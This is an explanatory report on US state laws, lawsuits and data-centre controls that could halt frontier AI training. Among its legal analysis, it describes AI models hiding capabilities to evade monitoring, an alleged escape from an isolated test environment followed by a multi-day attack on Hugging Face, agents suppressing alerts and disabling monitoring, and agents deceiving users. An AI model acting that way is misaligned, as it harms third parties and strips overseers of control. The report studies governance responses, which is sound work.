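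Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature pass amendments she had negotiated, according to Davis Polk, a law firm. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. On a literal reading, the June text had already taken effect on 19 March, 90 days after she first signed it, so New York's ban on dangerous deployment may have been in force for eight days.

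The amendment repealed the earlier article and replaced it with one close to SB 53 (New York State Senate, 2026). It has the same computing and revenue thresholds, the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same four kinds of critical safety incident. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats the frameworks and transparency reports as identical, although New York also requires its frameworks to be "in detail". The amendment removed the ban on dangerous deployment and the injunction clause. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

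New York still goes further than California in a few ways. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. The law also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, that can write rules, including new reporting requirements. New York could therefore demand earlier warning of dangerous training results without passing another statute. Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor of the bill, called it the strongest AI transparency law in the country, in a statement reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*.

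The amended act also contains a prohibition that does mention development. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement works more like a registration than a licence. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the section does not let the office refuse a filing because a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed.

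An older statute lets New York's attorney general ask a court to stop repeated illegal conduct in business. A judge could perhaps order an unregistered company to stop training in the state, but the company could end the halt by filing the registration form. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would work.

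Hochul announced on 21 September 2026 that registration would begin in November. The new office, DIGIT, opened its portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect (Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026)). DIGIT will review safety frameworks with a new research centre at Binghamton University, which will run its own evaluations of advanced systems. The state is also considering "kill switches" that could isolate or turn off an advanced model acting out of control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). Such a requirement would revive something like the shutdown capability in SB 1047, although the announcement left open who could use it.

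### Illinois audits and other state proposals

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It applies to the same models and large developers as the California and New York laws, and it has New York's 72-hour deadline and penalty amounts. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says the auditor checks whether the company has complied with its safety framework. The full report goes to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, and the public gets a redacted summary.

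An audit could make it much easier to prove that a company broke its framework. It is less useful for stopping a training run, because a yearly audit may come months after the run ends. Only the attorney general can enforce the law through civil penalties.

Sources disagree on the start dates. National Law Review says incident reporting begins in 2028, whereas Carahsoft, a government technology contractor, says 1 January 2027. The law firm Wilson Sonsini also says most provisions take effect in 2027, with the framework and audit duties coming later. Incident reporting probably begins in 2027.

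Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard because frontier developers will operate in all of them. This simplifies compliance, but it also means the common standard for the country's largest AI markets includes no power to halt training.

In their 2025 drafts, California's SB 813 would let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers or models, and AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state. Neither draft would let an official stop a training run.

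None of the three state laws bans training above a compute threshold, as action A would. Some legislators have proposed banning training for particular purposes instead. Tennessee's SB 1493, as filed in December 2025, would make it a felony to knowingly train an AI system to encourage suicide or to develop an emotional relationship with a user. Such a bill would cover training runs of any size, but only those with a prohibited purpose.

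### Enforcement so far

As of late November 2026, there has been little public enforcement. New York and Illinois cannot enforce their laws until January, though New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

California's law has applied since January 2026. Early in the year, the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and was directing companies to contact details on its website, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many incidents companies have reported, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office must publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, and the attorney general must do the same for reports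 from whistleblowers.

### A danger threshold crossed halfway through a run

Suppose that in 2028, with all three laws fully in force, a large developer starts a training run of 4 × 10^26 operations, which will take 58 days on 200,000 of the chips from the earlier example. On day 29, a test shows that the model can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon. In its framework, the company lists this capability as a danger threshold and promises to pause training until better safeguards are ready. Nobody has been hurt, and the model has not deceived anyone.

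In California, the result fits none of the four categories of critical safety incident, so the company does not have to report it as one, and the 15-day and 24-hour deadlines do not apply. No transparency report is due until release. If the company treats the test as part of an assessment of risks from internal use, the result belongs in its next quarterly summary, which might reach the state after the run has ended. An employee on the safety team could tell the attorney general the same day, with legal protection, and that may be the only way the state learns of the danger in time.

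If the company keeps training despite its promise, it breaks its framework and faces a penalty of up to $1 million. SB 53 provides no way to make it stop, so the attorney general would have to get a temporary injunction under other law within 29 days. A company whose framework never mentioned pausing would not owe the penalty. A company that had promised to pause could withdraw the promise on day 29 and publish the change up to 30 days later, when the run would be over. Leaving the old promise on its website in the meantime might count as a misleading statement, but that also carries only a penalty.

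New York's amended law applies only if the company develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in the state, for example if some of the engineers work there. If the law applies, the outcome is much the same. The 72-hour deadline does not start, and the result may appear in a quarterly summary to DIGIT. DIGIT must agree before a company can report on a different schedule, so it has more control over timing than its Californian counterpart. But DIGIT cannot order a pause, and the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provision of its own.

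The June 2025 version would not have required a report either, because a test result alone was not a safety incident. Once the danger was clear, the attorney general could have asked a court to block the model's release and its ordinary use inside the company, but the company could still have finished the training run.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as largely tracking SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so Illinois would probably receive no incident report either. The next yearly audit should show whether the company kept its promise to pause.

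The reporting duties would apply if the facts were slightly different. If the model had hidden its ability from the developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and its deception had increased the catastrophic risk, the company would have to report to California within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours. It would probably have to report to Illinois within 72 hours too. If the incident happened halfway through a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the company could argue that the model had not yet used enough computation to be a frontier model, so the incident was not yet reportable. The counterargument is that the statutes define a frontier developer to include anyone who has begun training such a model and intends to pass the threshold.

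| Law | Threshold | Duty during training | Maximum penalty | Power to stop a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Follow own framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk; send summaries of internal-use risk | $1 million per violation | None in the act; other legal remedies remain |
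| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million; developer's total training spend above $100 million | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million | None for the run itself; injunction against dangerous release or internal use |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended, from January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | File a disclosure statement; follow own framework; report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if life is at imminent risk; send summaries of internal-use risk | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not filing | None based on danger; developing a model in the state without filing is unlawful |
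| Illinois SB 315, in stages from January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | File a disclosure statement; report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if life is at imminent risk; from 2028, follow own framework and undergo yearly audits | $1 million, then $3 million | No known power; enforcement is through civil penalties |

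## Lawsuits asking state courts to stop AI development

A state with no AI statute can still ask a judge to stop a training run. This approach (action C) relies on public nuisance law and on consumer protection laws that forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. Between June and November 2026, at least eleven states sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, under such laws. Most of their demands concern how ChatGPT treats children and other vulnerable users. But Florida has asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing any new model without outside approval, and eight other states reportedly want a bar on models that can improve themselves. California, where OpenAI is based, appears to want safer practices instead.

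### The older law a state can use

Section 3479 of California's Civil Code defines a nuisance broadly, to include anything "injurious to health" and any obstruction of the free use of property that interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. Under section 3480, a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time, even if some suffer more than others. The interference must also be substantial and unreasonable, as the California Supreme Court held in 1997 when it upheld an injunction that kept members of a street gang from gathering in a San Jose neighbourhood. An interference is unreasonable if its harm outweighs the social usefulness of the conduct that causes it.

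The state must prove that the defendant created or helped create the nuisance, but not that the defendant broke any other law. Section 3494 then lets an authorised public official abate the nuisance, usually by getting a court to order its removal. Under section 3482, a company has a defence if a statute expressly authorised what it did. SB 53 is unlikely to provide this defence, because it sets out what frontier developers must publish and report but does not authorise any training run.

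California's unfair competition law is just as broad. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code prohibits "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and the state can win by proving any one of the three. A practice is unlawful if it breaks almost any other law, and fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The meaning of "unfair" is less settled. Some courts weigh a practice's harm to consumers against its usefulness, while others ask whether it conflicts with a policy found in existing legislation. Section 17203 lets a judge issue an injunction against anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in such a practice. "Proposes to engage" could cover a training run that a company has planned but not begun.

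To stop a training run before trial, a state needs a temporary injunction. A California judge considers how likely the state is to win and which side would suffer more in the meantime. A 1983 decision about a toxic waste site helps the state when it sues under a statute that specifically provides for injunctions, as section 17203 does. If the state shows it will probably win, the judge presumes the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. A developer can rebut this by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, and the judge then compares the actual harms on both sides.

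Florida's ordinary test has four parts: a substantial likelihood of winning, a likelihood of irreparable harm, no adequate alternative such as damages, and a benefit to the public interest. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that the state's lawyers argue likelihood of success alone is enough under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. If the judge agrees, the state will still have to show that developing new models probably breaks the act, but it will not have to prove separately that they threaten irreparable harm.

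### Florida's request to stop new models

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 in the state circuit court for Highlands County. Four of the ten counts rely on the Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The others include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance. Uthmeier asked the court to declare the marketing and sale of ChatGPT in Florida a public nuisance and to stop OpenAI from collecting young children's data without parental consent and from misrepresenting the product's risks. He also sought damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. None of these demands was for a halt to model development.

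OpenAI moved the case to federal court on 2 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. The company argued that the suit raised a federal question because it cited the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. Florida replied that it cited the act only to show that OpenAI's practices were unfair under state law (WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026)).

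In September the federal court sent the case back to state court, holding that it had no jurisdiction and that complete preemption did not apply, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Complete preemption is a rare doctrine that turns a state claim into a federal one when a federal statute thoroughly dominates the subject. The ruling settled only which court would hear the case. OpenAI can still argue in Highlands County that ordinary preemption defeats some of Florida's claims.

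On 28 September, Uthmeier went much further and asked the state court for a temporary injunction. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists six things he wants the judge to forbid. Five concern the existing product, such as offering ChatGPT to minors or misrepresenting it as safe or human. The other is developing any AI model without "independent third-party guardrails and approval". No public body is responsible for approving AI models, so an order in those words would halt OpenAI's training runs until the judge or the parties found someone to approve the models.

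Uthmeier relied heavily on statements by people close to OpenAI. The motion quotes Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, who wrote in September that he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (WUSF's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026)). It also quotes Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. Because Altman had called for the industry to slow down, Uthmeier described the injunction as one that "the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed" (Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*).

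These statements are useful evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger, but they do not amount to consent. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development* reports that OpenAI told Axios it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". A company can consistently favour a slowdown that also binds its rivals while opposing one that applies only to itself.

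On 25 September, three days before the motion, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri told reporters that training would resume only when the company was confident that additional safeguards were in place. OpenAI can therefore argue that a judge has no urgent reason to forbid what it isn't doing. Florida can answer that OpenAI alone decides when to start again. Courts are generally reluctant to dismiss a case merely because the defendant has stopped voluntarily, since it could resume as soon as the case ended. The pause also makes it harder for OpenAI to claim that any interruption would seriously harm it.

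The motion has serious legal weaknesses. A temporary injunction normally preserves the plaintiff's ability to get what it ultimately asks for, and Florida's original complaint did not ask the court to stop development. Uthmeier would probably have to amend the complaint, since its request for "other and further relief" is weak support for such a broad order.

The consumer statute also applies only to "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing goods and services. Training an unreleased model doesn't obviously fit that definition. The state could respond that OpenAI develops models in order to sell them and that the complaint already objects to inadequate safety testing. But a judge might reasonably decide that the act protects Floridians only from the product they already use.

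The nuisance claim avoids the "trade or commerce" problem, but Uthmeier may have to rely on the common law because the statute he cites, section 60.05 of the Florida Statutes, is mainly about buildings and other places where a nuisance exists. The injunction would also have to cover training in other states, which raises a separate constitutional question.

Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* still listed the motion as under deliberation on 18 November 2026.

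### The eight states and self-improving models

On 14 October 2026, eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Arizona's attorney general is a Democrat, and those of Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia are Republicans. The eight accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, and of creating a public nuisance by endangering residents' health.

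Filing separately in state court makes tactical sense. A company can often move a lawsuit to federal court when the parties are citizens of different states, but a state is not a citizen for this purpose. OpenAI would need another legal ground for moving a state's lawsuit, and the one it tried in Florida failed.

Most of the relief the states seek resembles Florida's original demands. They want changes to how ChatGPT operates, especially with young users, along with penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young people who were harmed. They also want to restrict the development of models that can improve themselves. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* reports that the proposed bar would apply unless OpenAI can "ensure" that such models are aligned with human values, while Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that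 OpenAI would have to "show" that they are.

Whether the order stops anything could depend on whether OpenAI has to show alignment or ensure it. To show alignment, OpenAI could submit test results and expert testimony, and the judge would decide whether they were good enough. To ensure it, OpenAI would need to give a guarantee that no developer can honestly give at present, so the requirement would be close to a ban on self-improving models.

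"Self-improving" is also hard to define. California's complaint describes recursive self-improvement as AI models building the next generation of models. If that includes a model that writes some of its successor's code, the ban could cover almost any frontier model. OpenAI could continue with most of its current work if the definition includes only models that design and train their successors without human help.

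The demand is broad because some of the states are suing over more than chatbots. One of the eight filings cites "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, cited incidents in which agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into other companies and deceived their users. But the claims rest mainly on harm to ChatGPT's users. A state can prove that a chatbot gave a teenager dangerous advice without having evidence for restricting a different, unreleased model.

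In response, OpenAI said that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman in state court on 23 October, also under consumer protection law, alleging that ChatGPT gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

### California's case about testing and training

California's suit is narrower, but its facts apply much more directly to AI training. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the unfair competition law and the public nuisance provision described above.

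The central event took place in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment that should have been isolated and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents acting together. According to Bonta, OpenAI learned of it only days later, from Hugging Face.

Bonta calls the attack foreseeable. He alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and tests models, knew these models could behave deceptively and destructively, and missed signs of earlier escapes. According to the complaint, OpenAI and others have since identified similar attacks by OpenAI's agents on code databases, public information websites and a foreign government's health records, and OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than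 80 times during testing. Uthmeier's motion cites reports of tens of thousands of security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. The two figures probably count different things, so each court would need to know what qualifies as an incident before relying on its figure.

The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. In the complaint, California praises AI's potential in science and medicine and argues that developers can achieve it only if they build models safely. The suit does not seek a general halt to training, but an injunction could still stop a particular run, for instance if a judge barred OpenAI from letting a model act in a test environment until the isolation and monitoring were fixed.

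The complaint does not list SB 53 among its legal grounds, but Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If any of those policies were part of OpenAI's SB 53 framework, the state could add the breach to its case as an "unlawful" practice.

The suit could also give the state information that SB 53 does not. Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstruction, alleging that it answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to hand over internal records and make its engineers testify under oath. Even if California never wins an injunction, it could learn how the company decides whether a run is safe to continue.

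Pusateri objected that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also cited OpenAI's strengthened safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published. His first point is a weak legal defence, because a factory owner cannot excuse pollution by pointing out that other factories pollute too. The safeguards matter more, because a judge deciding whether to grant an injunction will consider whether the attacks are likely to happen again.

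| State suit | Court | Main legal grounds | What it asks for on development | Status when last reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, complaint of 1 June 2026 | Highlands County circuit court | Consumer protection, negligence, defective product, nuisance | Nothing specific; concerns ChatGPT as sold in Florida | Back in state court since September |
| Florida, motion of 28 September | Same | Same | A stop to new models without outside guardrails and approval | Undecided on 18 November |
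| Eight states, 14 October | Each state's own courts | Consumer protection, nuisance | A bar on self-improving models unless aligned | Pending |
| California, 16 November | San Francisco Superior Court | Unfair competition, nuisance | Safer development and testing | Pending |

### The nonprofits' suit

Every suit in the table is against OpenAI, so an order to halt development in any of them would leave its rivals free to continue. On 12 November 2026, nonprofit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, seeking to stop or restrict AI development. Suing several companies partly addresses OpenAI's complaint about being singled out. But unlike a state, the nonprofits must show standing, a personal stake that entitles them to sue.

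Nuisance law is of little help to private plaintiffs, because section 3493 of California's Civil Code lets them sue over a public nuisance only if it causes them a special injury. The state's unfair competition law is more promising. It lets private plaintiffs sue if they have lost money or property because of the challenged practice, and the California Supreme Court read that requirement generously in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* in 2023.

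The medical association objected to an Aetna policy that allegedly punished doctors for referring patients outside the insurer's network. Its staff spent time investigating the policy, advising doctors and preparing materials for them. The court held that diverting staff time could count as a loss of money or property. To qualify, an organisation must have a genuine mission that existed before the dispute, and it must spend the resources in response to a threat to that mission. It cannot count money spent on the lawsuit or on preparing for it.

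A nonprofit would fit this rule well if it already helped small organisations with cybersecurity and spent weeks advising them after the Hugging Face attack. A group founded to campaign against AI companies would have more trouble, since it would have campaigned anyway. Each plaintiff would also have to connect its costs to each company's conduct, and the Hugging Face attack is evidence against OpenAI, not Meta. Pusateri's remark that every major lab had found the same problem might help the nonprofits here more than it helps OpenAI.

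Standing also affects which court can hear the case. Federal courts apply a stricter rule, and in 2024 the US Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot create standing simply by spending money to oppose a policy. If the companies moved the suit to federal court and persuaded a judge that the nonprofits lacked federal standing, the judge would have to send it back to state court. Private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under the unfair competition law, so the nonprofits' main remedy would be an injunction.

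### Lead paint and opioids

Whether nuisance law covers AI depends partly on the state. California's best precedent is *People v. ConAgra*, in which ten cities and counties sued companies that had sold lead paint decades earlier. A trial judge ordered three of the companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to remove the paint from homes. In 2017 the state's Court of Appeal upheld their liability for homes built before 1951, even though they no longer controlled the paint, because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing that it was dangerous. Bonta's repeated claim that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" would help meet the same standard.

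The Oklahoma Supreme Court took the opposite view in 2021, when it threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of opioids. The court gave three reasons for not applying nuisance law to lawful products: selling a product rarely violates a right the public shares, such as the right to use a road or breathe clean air; a manufacturer usually loses control of its product after the sale; and the manufacturer could remain liable indefinitely for how other people use the product. The judges also thought that making policy on such a problem was the legislature's job.

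California's complaint could survive much of this reasoning because it concerns OpenAI's own conduct. Nobody had bought the experimental models, OpenAI was responsible for containing them, and the harm came from its own tests. This seems closer to storing explosives badly, which nuisance law has long covered, than to selling pills. The public right is harder to identify. Bonta can argue that everyone depends on computer networks being free from attack by strangers' AI agents, while OpenAI can argue that a break-in violates the private rights of the company it hits.

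The Florida and eight-state claims about ChatGPT look much more like the opioid case, since they concern a product and its users. But OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers and can change it quickly, so it keeps far more control over its product than a drug company does. Courts have also begun to apply nuisance law to technology companies. New Mexico won a $567 million nuisance abatement order against Meta in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

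Neither *ConAgra* nor the opioid case involved stopping work on a future product. In *ConAgra*, the paint was already on the walls, and the companies had to pay to clean it up. A state that proves its nuisance claim against an AI developer would still have to persuade a judge that this old cause of action supports a very different remedy, an order to stop development.

### From a past break-in to a future training run

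Section 17203 covers a company that "has engaged" in unfair competition, but because an injunction is meant to prevent future harm, California courts still generally require a reasonable chance that the company will do so again. The 80 or more losses of control and the similar attacks on other targets therefore matter more for an injunction than the Hugging Face attack alone. Bonta also cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

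The July break-in supports an order against some parts of training much better than others. Early in a run, a model learns mostly from stored data and does not act on anything outside the training program. Later, when it practises by running code, an agent that escapes can attack somebody's computer, much as the agents did in July. A judge could reasonably forbid that kind of practice until the isolation works. The break-in would be a much weaker reason to stop the early part of the run, which could not have caused it.

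To stop all training, a state would have to prove that the finished model itself would probably cause a catastrophe. Courts are reluctant to stop a nuisance before it exists, but they sometimes do. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close a hazardous waste landfill and remove the waste, although the state had licensed the site and no disaster had happened. Experts had testified that the ground above an abandoned mine could sink and that the chemicals could leak or explode. One justice added that courts should accept a lower probability of harm when the harm would be severe.

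His principle helps the attorneys general, because the harm they fear could hardly be more severe. But the landfill experts could describe the mine, the soil and the chemicals in the drums, whereas AI experts disagree over whether a particular training run would produce a model that escapes human control. There is also no agreed way to measure Christiano's "meaningful risk". Under *Jacobson*, courts defer to legislatures in such disputes, but an attorney general who sues under general law does not get that deference and has to convince the judge with evidence.

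### Weighing the harm against the benefits

Judges consider how socially useful conduct is when they decide whether it is unreasonable, and often again when they choose a remedy. In 1970, New York's highest court considered it in choosing a remedy for dust and vibration from a cement plant. The plant was a nuisance, but it had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people, while the neighbours' permanent losses came to $185,000. The court let the plant keep running once the owner had paid for those losses.

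AI companies can cite much larger sums. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that found California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. A judge asked to stop all training would hear extensive arguments about investment, jobs and medical research.

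These figures are less persuasive against a narrower or shorter order. Better isolation of test environments might delay OpenAI by a few weeks, and the company accepted a pause of its own in September. A temporary stop would also leave existing models on sale, so the public would lose only the benefits of getting the next one sooner. Money could compensate the handful of neighbours in the cement case, but not the victims of a mass-casualty attack. Courts are also generally less willing to let a defendant pay to continue when public health is at stake.

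Florida's consumer law uses a similar test for unfair practices. The injury must be substantial, benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it, and consumers must not have been able to reasonably avoid it. A family with a suicidal teenager can try to meet that test with evidence about one person and one product, but a state challenging a training run would have to estimate a model's harms and benefits before anyone had used it.

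### Whether a judge could supervise the order

A court can hold a company in contempt only if the order makes clear what the company must not do. Florida's court rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail without referring to another document. To meet that standard, an order requiring "independent third-party guardrails and approval" would have to name the third party or explain how to choose one, list the tests, and define what counts as developing a model. Otherwise OpenAI could not tell whether it was allowed to fix a bug or fine-tune an old model. The phrase "aligned with human values" is even less clear, because researchers have no accepted test for it.

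Judges can enforce a more technical order. Such an order could forbid OpenAI from letting models run code during training unless the network is isolated, require an outside inspector to test the isolation, and make the company stop the run and save a checkpoint after any escape. Section 17203 allows courts to appoint a receiver, and courts have long used independent monitors to supervise prisons and companies. The monitor would need full access to the company's systems and expertise that few people outside the AI companies have.

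OpenAI could argue that a regulator, not a court, should decide whether to halt AI training. California courts sometimes refuse to issue an injunction under the unfair competition law if it would require them to decide complex economic policy or take over an agency's work. In 2011 the US Supreme Court likewise rejected a federal nuisance suit that asked judges to limit power companies' carbon emissions, because Congress had given that decision to the Environmental Protection Agency. But neither Congress nor California has given any agency the decision about AI training. OpenAI would say that legislators considered stronger controls in 2024 and eventually settled on disclosure requirements. The state would respond that a court shouldn't ignore a proven danger just because it has no regulator.

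The form of an order also affects whether it stays in force during an appeal. In California, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that requires a company to do something new, but usually not one that only forbids conduct. An order to stop a training run might therefore remain in force for months while OpenAI appealed, whereas an order to build better safeguards might not. OpenAI would argue that an order to halt also requires something new, because it disrupts work already under way.

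A settlement could avoid many of these problems. OpenAI and an attorney general could agree on a list of safeguards, an inspector and the conditions for pausing a training run, and then ask the judge to approve the agreement as a court order. They could write the technical details themselves, and the state could later enforce the order without proving that AI training is a nuisance.

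## Data-centre permits, electricity supply and emergency orders

A training run needs a building, cooling and a lot of electricity, and state or local officials have some control over all three. They can refuse a data centre any of these (action D) because of noise or strain on the grid, without having to prove to a judge that AI is dangerous. Texas and New York both paused new data centres on such grounds in 2026, but did not stop those already operating. A governor would probably need emergency powers to stop a run already under way. Those powers are much broader, though courts and legislatures in several states have cut them back since 2020.

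### Who controls a data centre

| Control | Who decides | Legal ground | Effect on a cluster already running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City or county | Police power that the state delegates | Usually none, because a lawful existing use may continue |
| Environmental permits | State agency or regional air district | Federal Clean Air Act and state law | Can stop generators that break their permit, but not chips that run on grid power |
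| Water | Local supplier, under state law | Protection of the public supply | Can ration water in a shortage |
| Grid connection | Utility and grid operator, under state regulators | Reliability and fair rates | Can cut power briefly when the grid runs short |

Zoning is the quickest of these powers for a worried community to use. A California city council can freeze a type of development by a four-fifths vote if it finds an immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare. The freeze lasts 45 days at first and can be extended to two years in total. Under SB 53, the city cannot cite catastrophic AI risk as the threat.

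Utilities generally must serve customers without unreasonable discrimination. To refuse to supply a data centre, a state commission would need a reason related to the grid or its costs. Refusing because of what the customer computes would probably require new legislation.

Officials can occasionally interrupt a working data centre. Texas's Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, imposed disclosure and curtailment duties on electricity users of 75 megawatts (MW) or more, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Newly connected users of that size must be able to reduce their demand when the grid operator cuts customers off to prevent a wider blackout. A developer training a model there would save a checkpoint and resume training some hours later.

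### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered the largest pause. He directed the Public Utility Commission and ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid, to audit every data centre seeking a connection before any project moved forward. The required disclosures, listed in the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), covered each project's owners, tax breaks, power and water use, and effects on neighbours, but not what its computers would be used for.

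ERCOT had requests for more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record peak, and about 90 per cent of them came from data centres. On the day of the directive, it suspended its first group study of large users and stopped approving the connection of data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. ERCOT did not disconnect anyone, but stopping approvals could leave a finished data centre full of chips without grid power, which is the closest the pause came to stopping a training run.

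National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) also notes that the pause might not apply in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or to sites that ran entirely on their own generators. Abbott narrowed the gap for self-powered sites on 21 September, when he told the state's environmental agency to halt data-centre permits, including those for air pollution. Campaigners noticed that some construction permits were still going through, and the agency suspended them and shut down its automated filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

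By 16 November the agency was issuing permits again, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign, as of 28 November, that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause. ERCOT's audit reports are due on 10 December, and the commission plans to discuss them a week later. On 3 November Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passes new laws. She takes office in January, so the pause could well outlast the audit that justified it.

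### Moratoria in Maine, New York and elsewhere

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium on new data centres. LD 307 would have stopped towns and state agencies from accepting or approving applications for data centres of 20 MW or more until 1 November 2027 (W.Media's *Maine’s Governor vetoes LD 307 bill that halts new data center development* (2026)). Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on 24 April 2026, saying it would hurt an area that needed an economic boost. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported that support for the bill was well short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto.

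New York went further on 4 June, when its legislature passed a bill for a one-year moratorium on certain permits for large data centres. The vote was 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Governor Hochul had opposed an outright pause in May, but on 14 July she ordered one for up to a year. Her order covers data centres that can draw at least 50 MW, while the bill's threshold is 20 MW. She has until the end of 2026 to sign the bill, veto it or request amendments (WXXI News, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, 2026).

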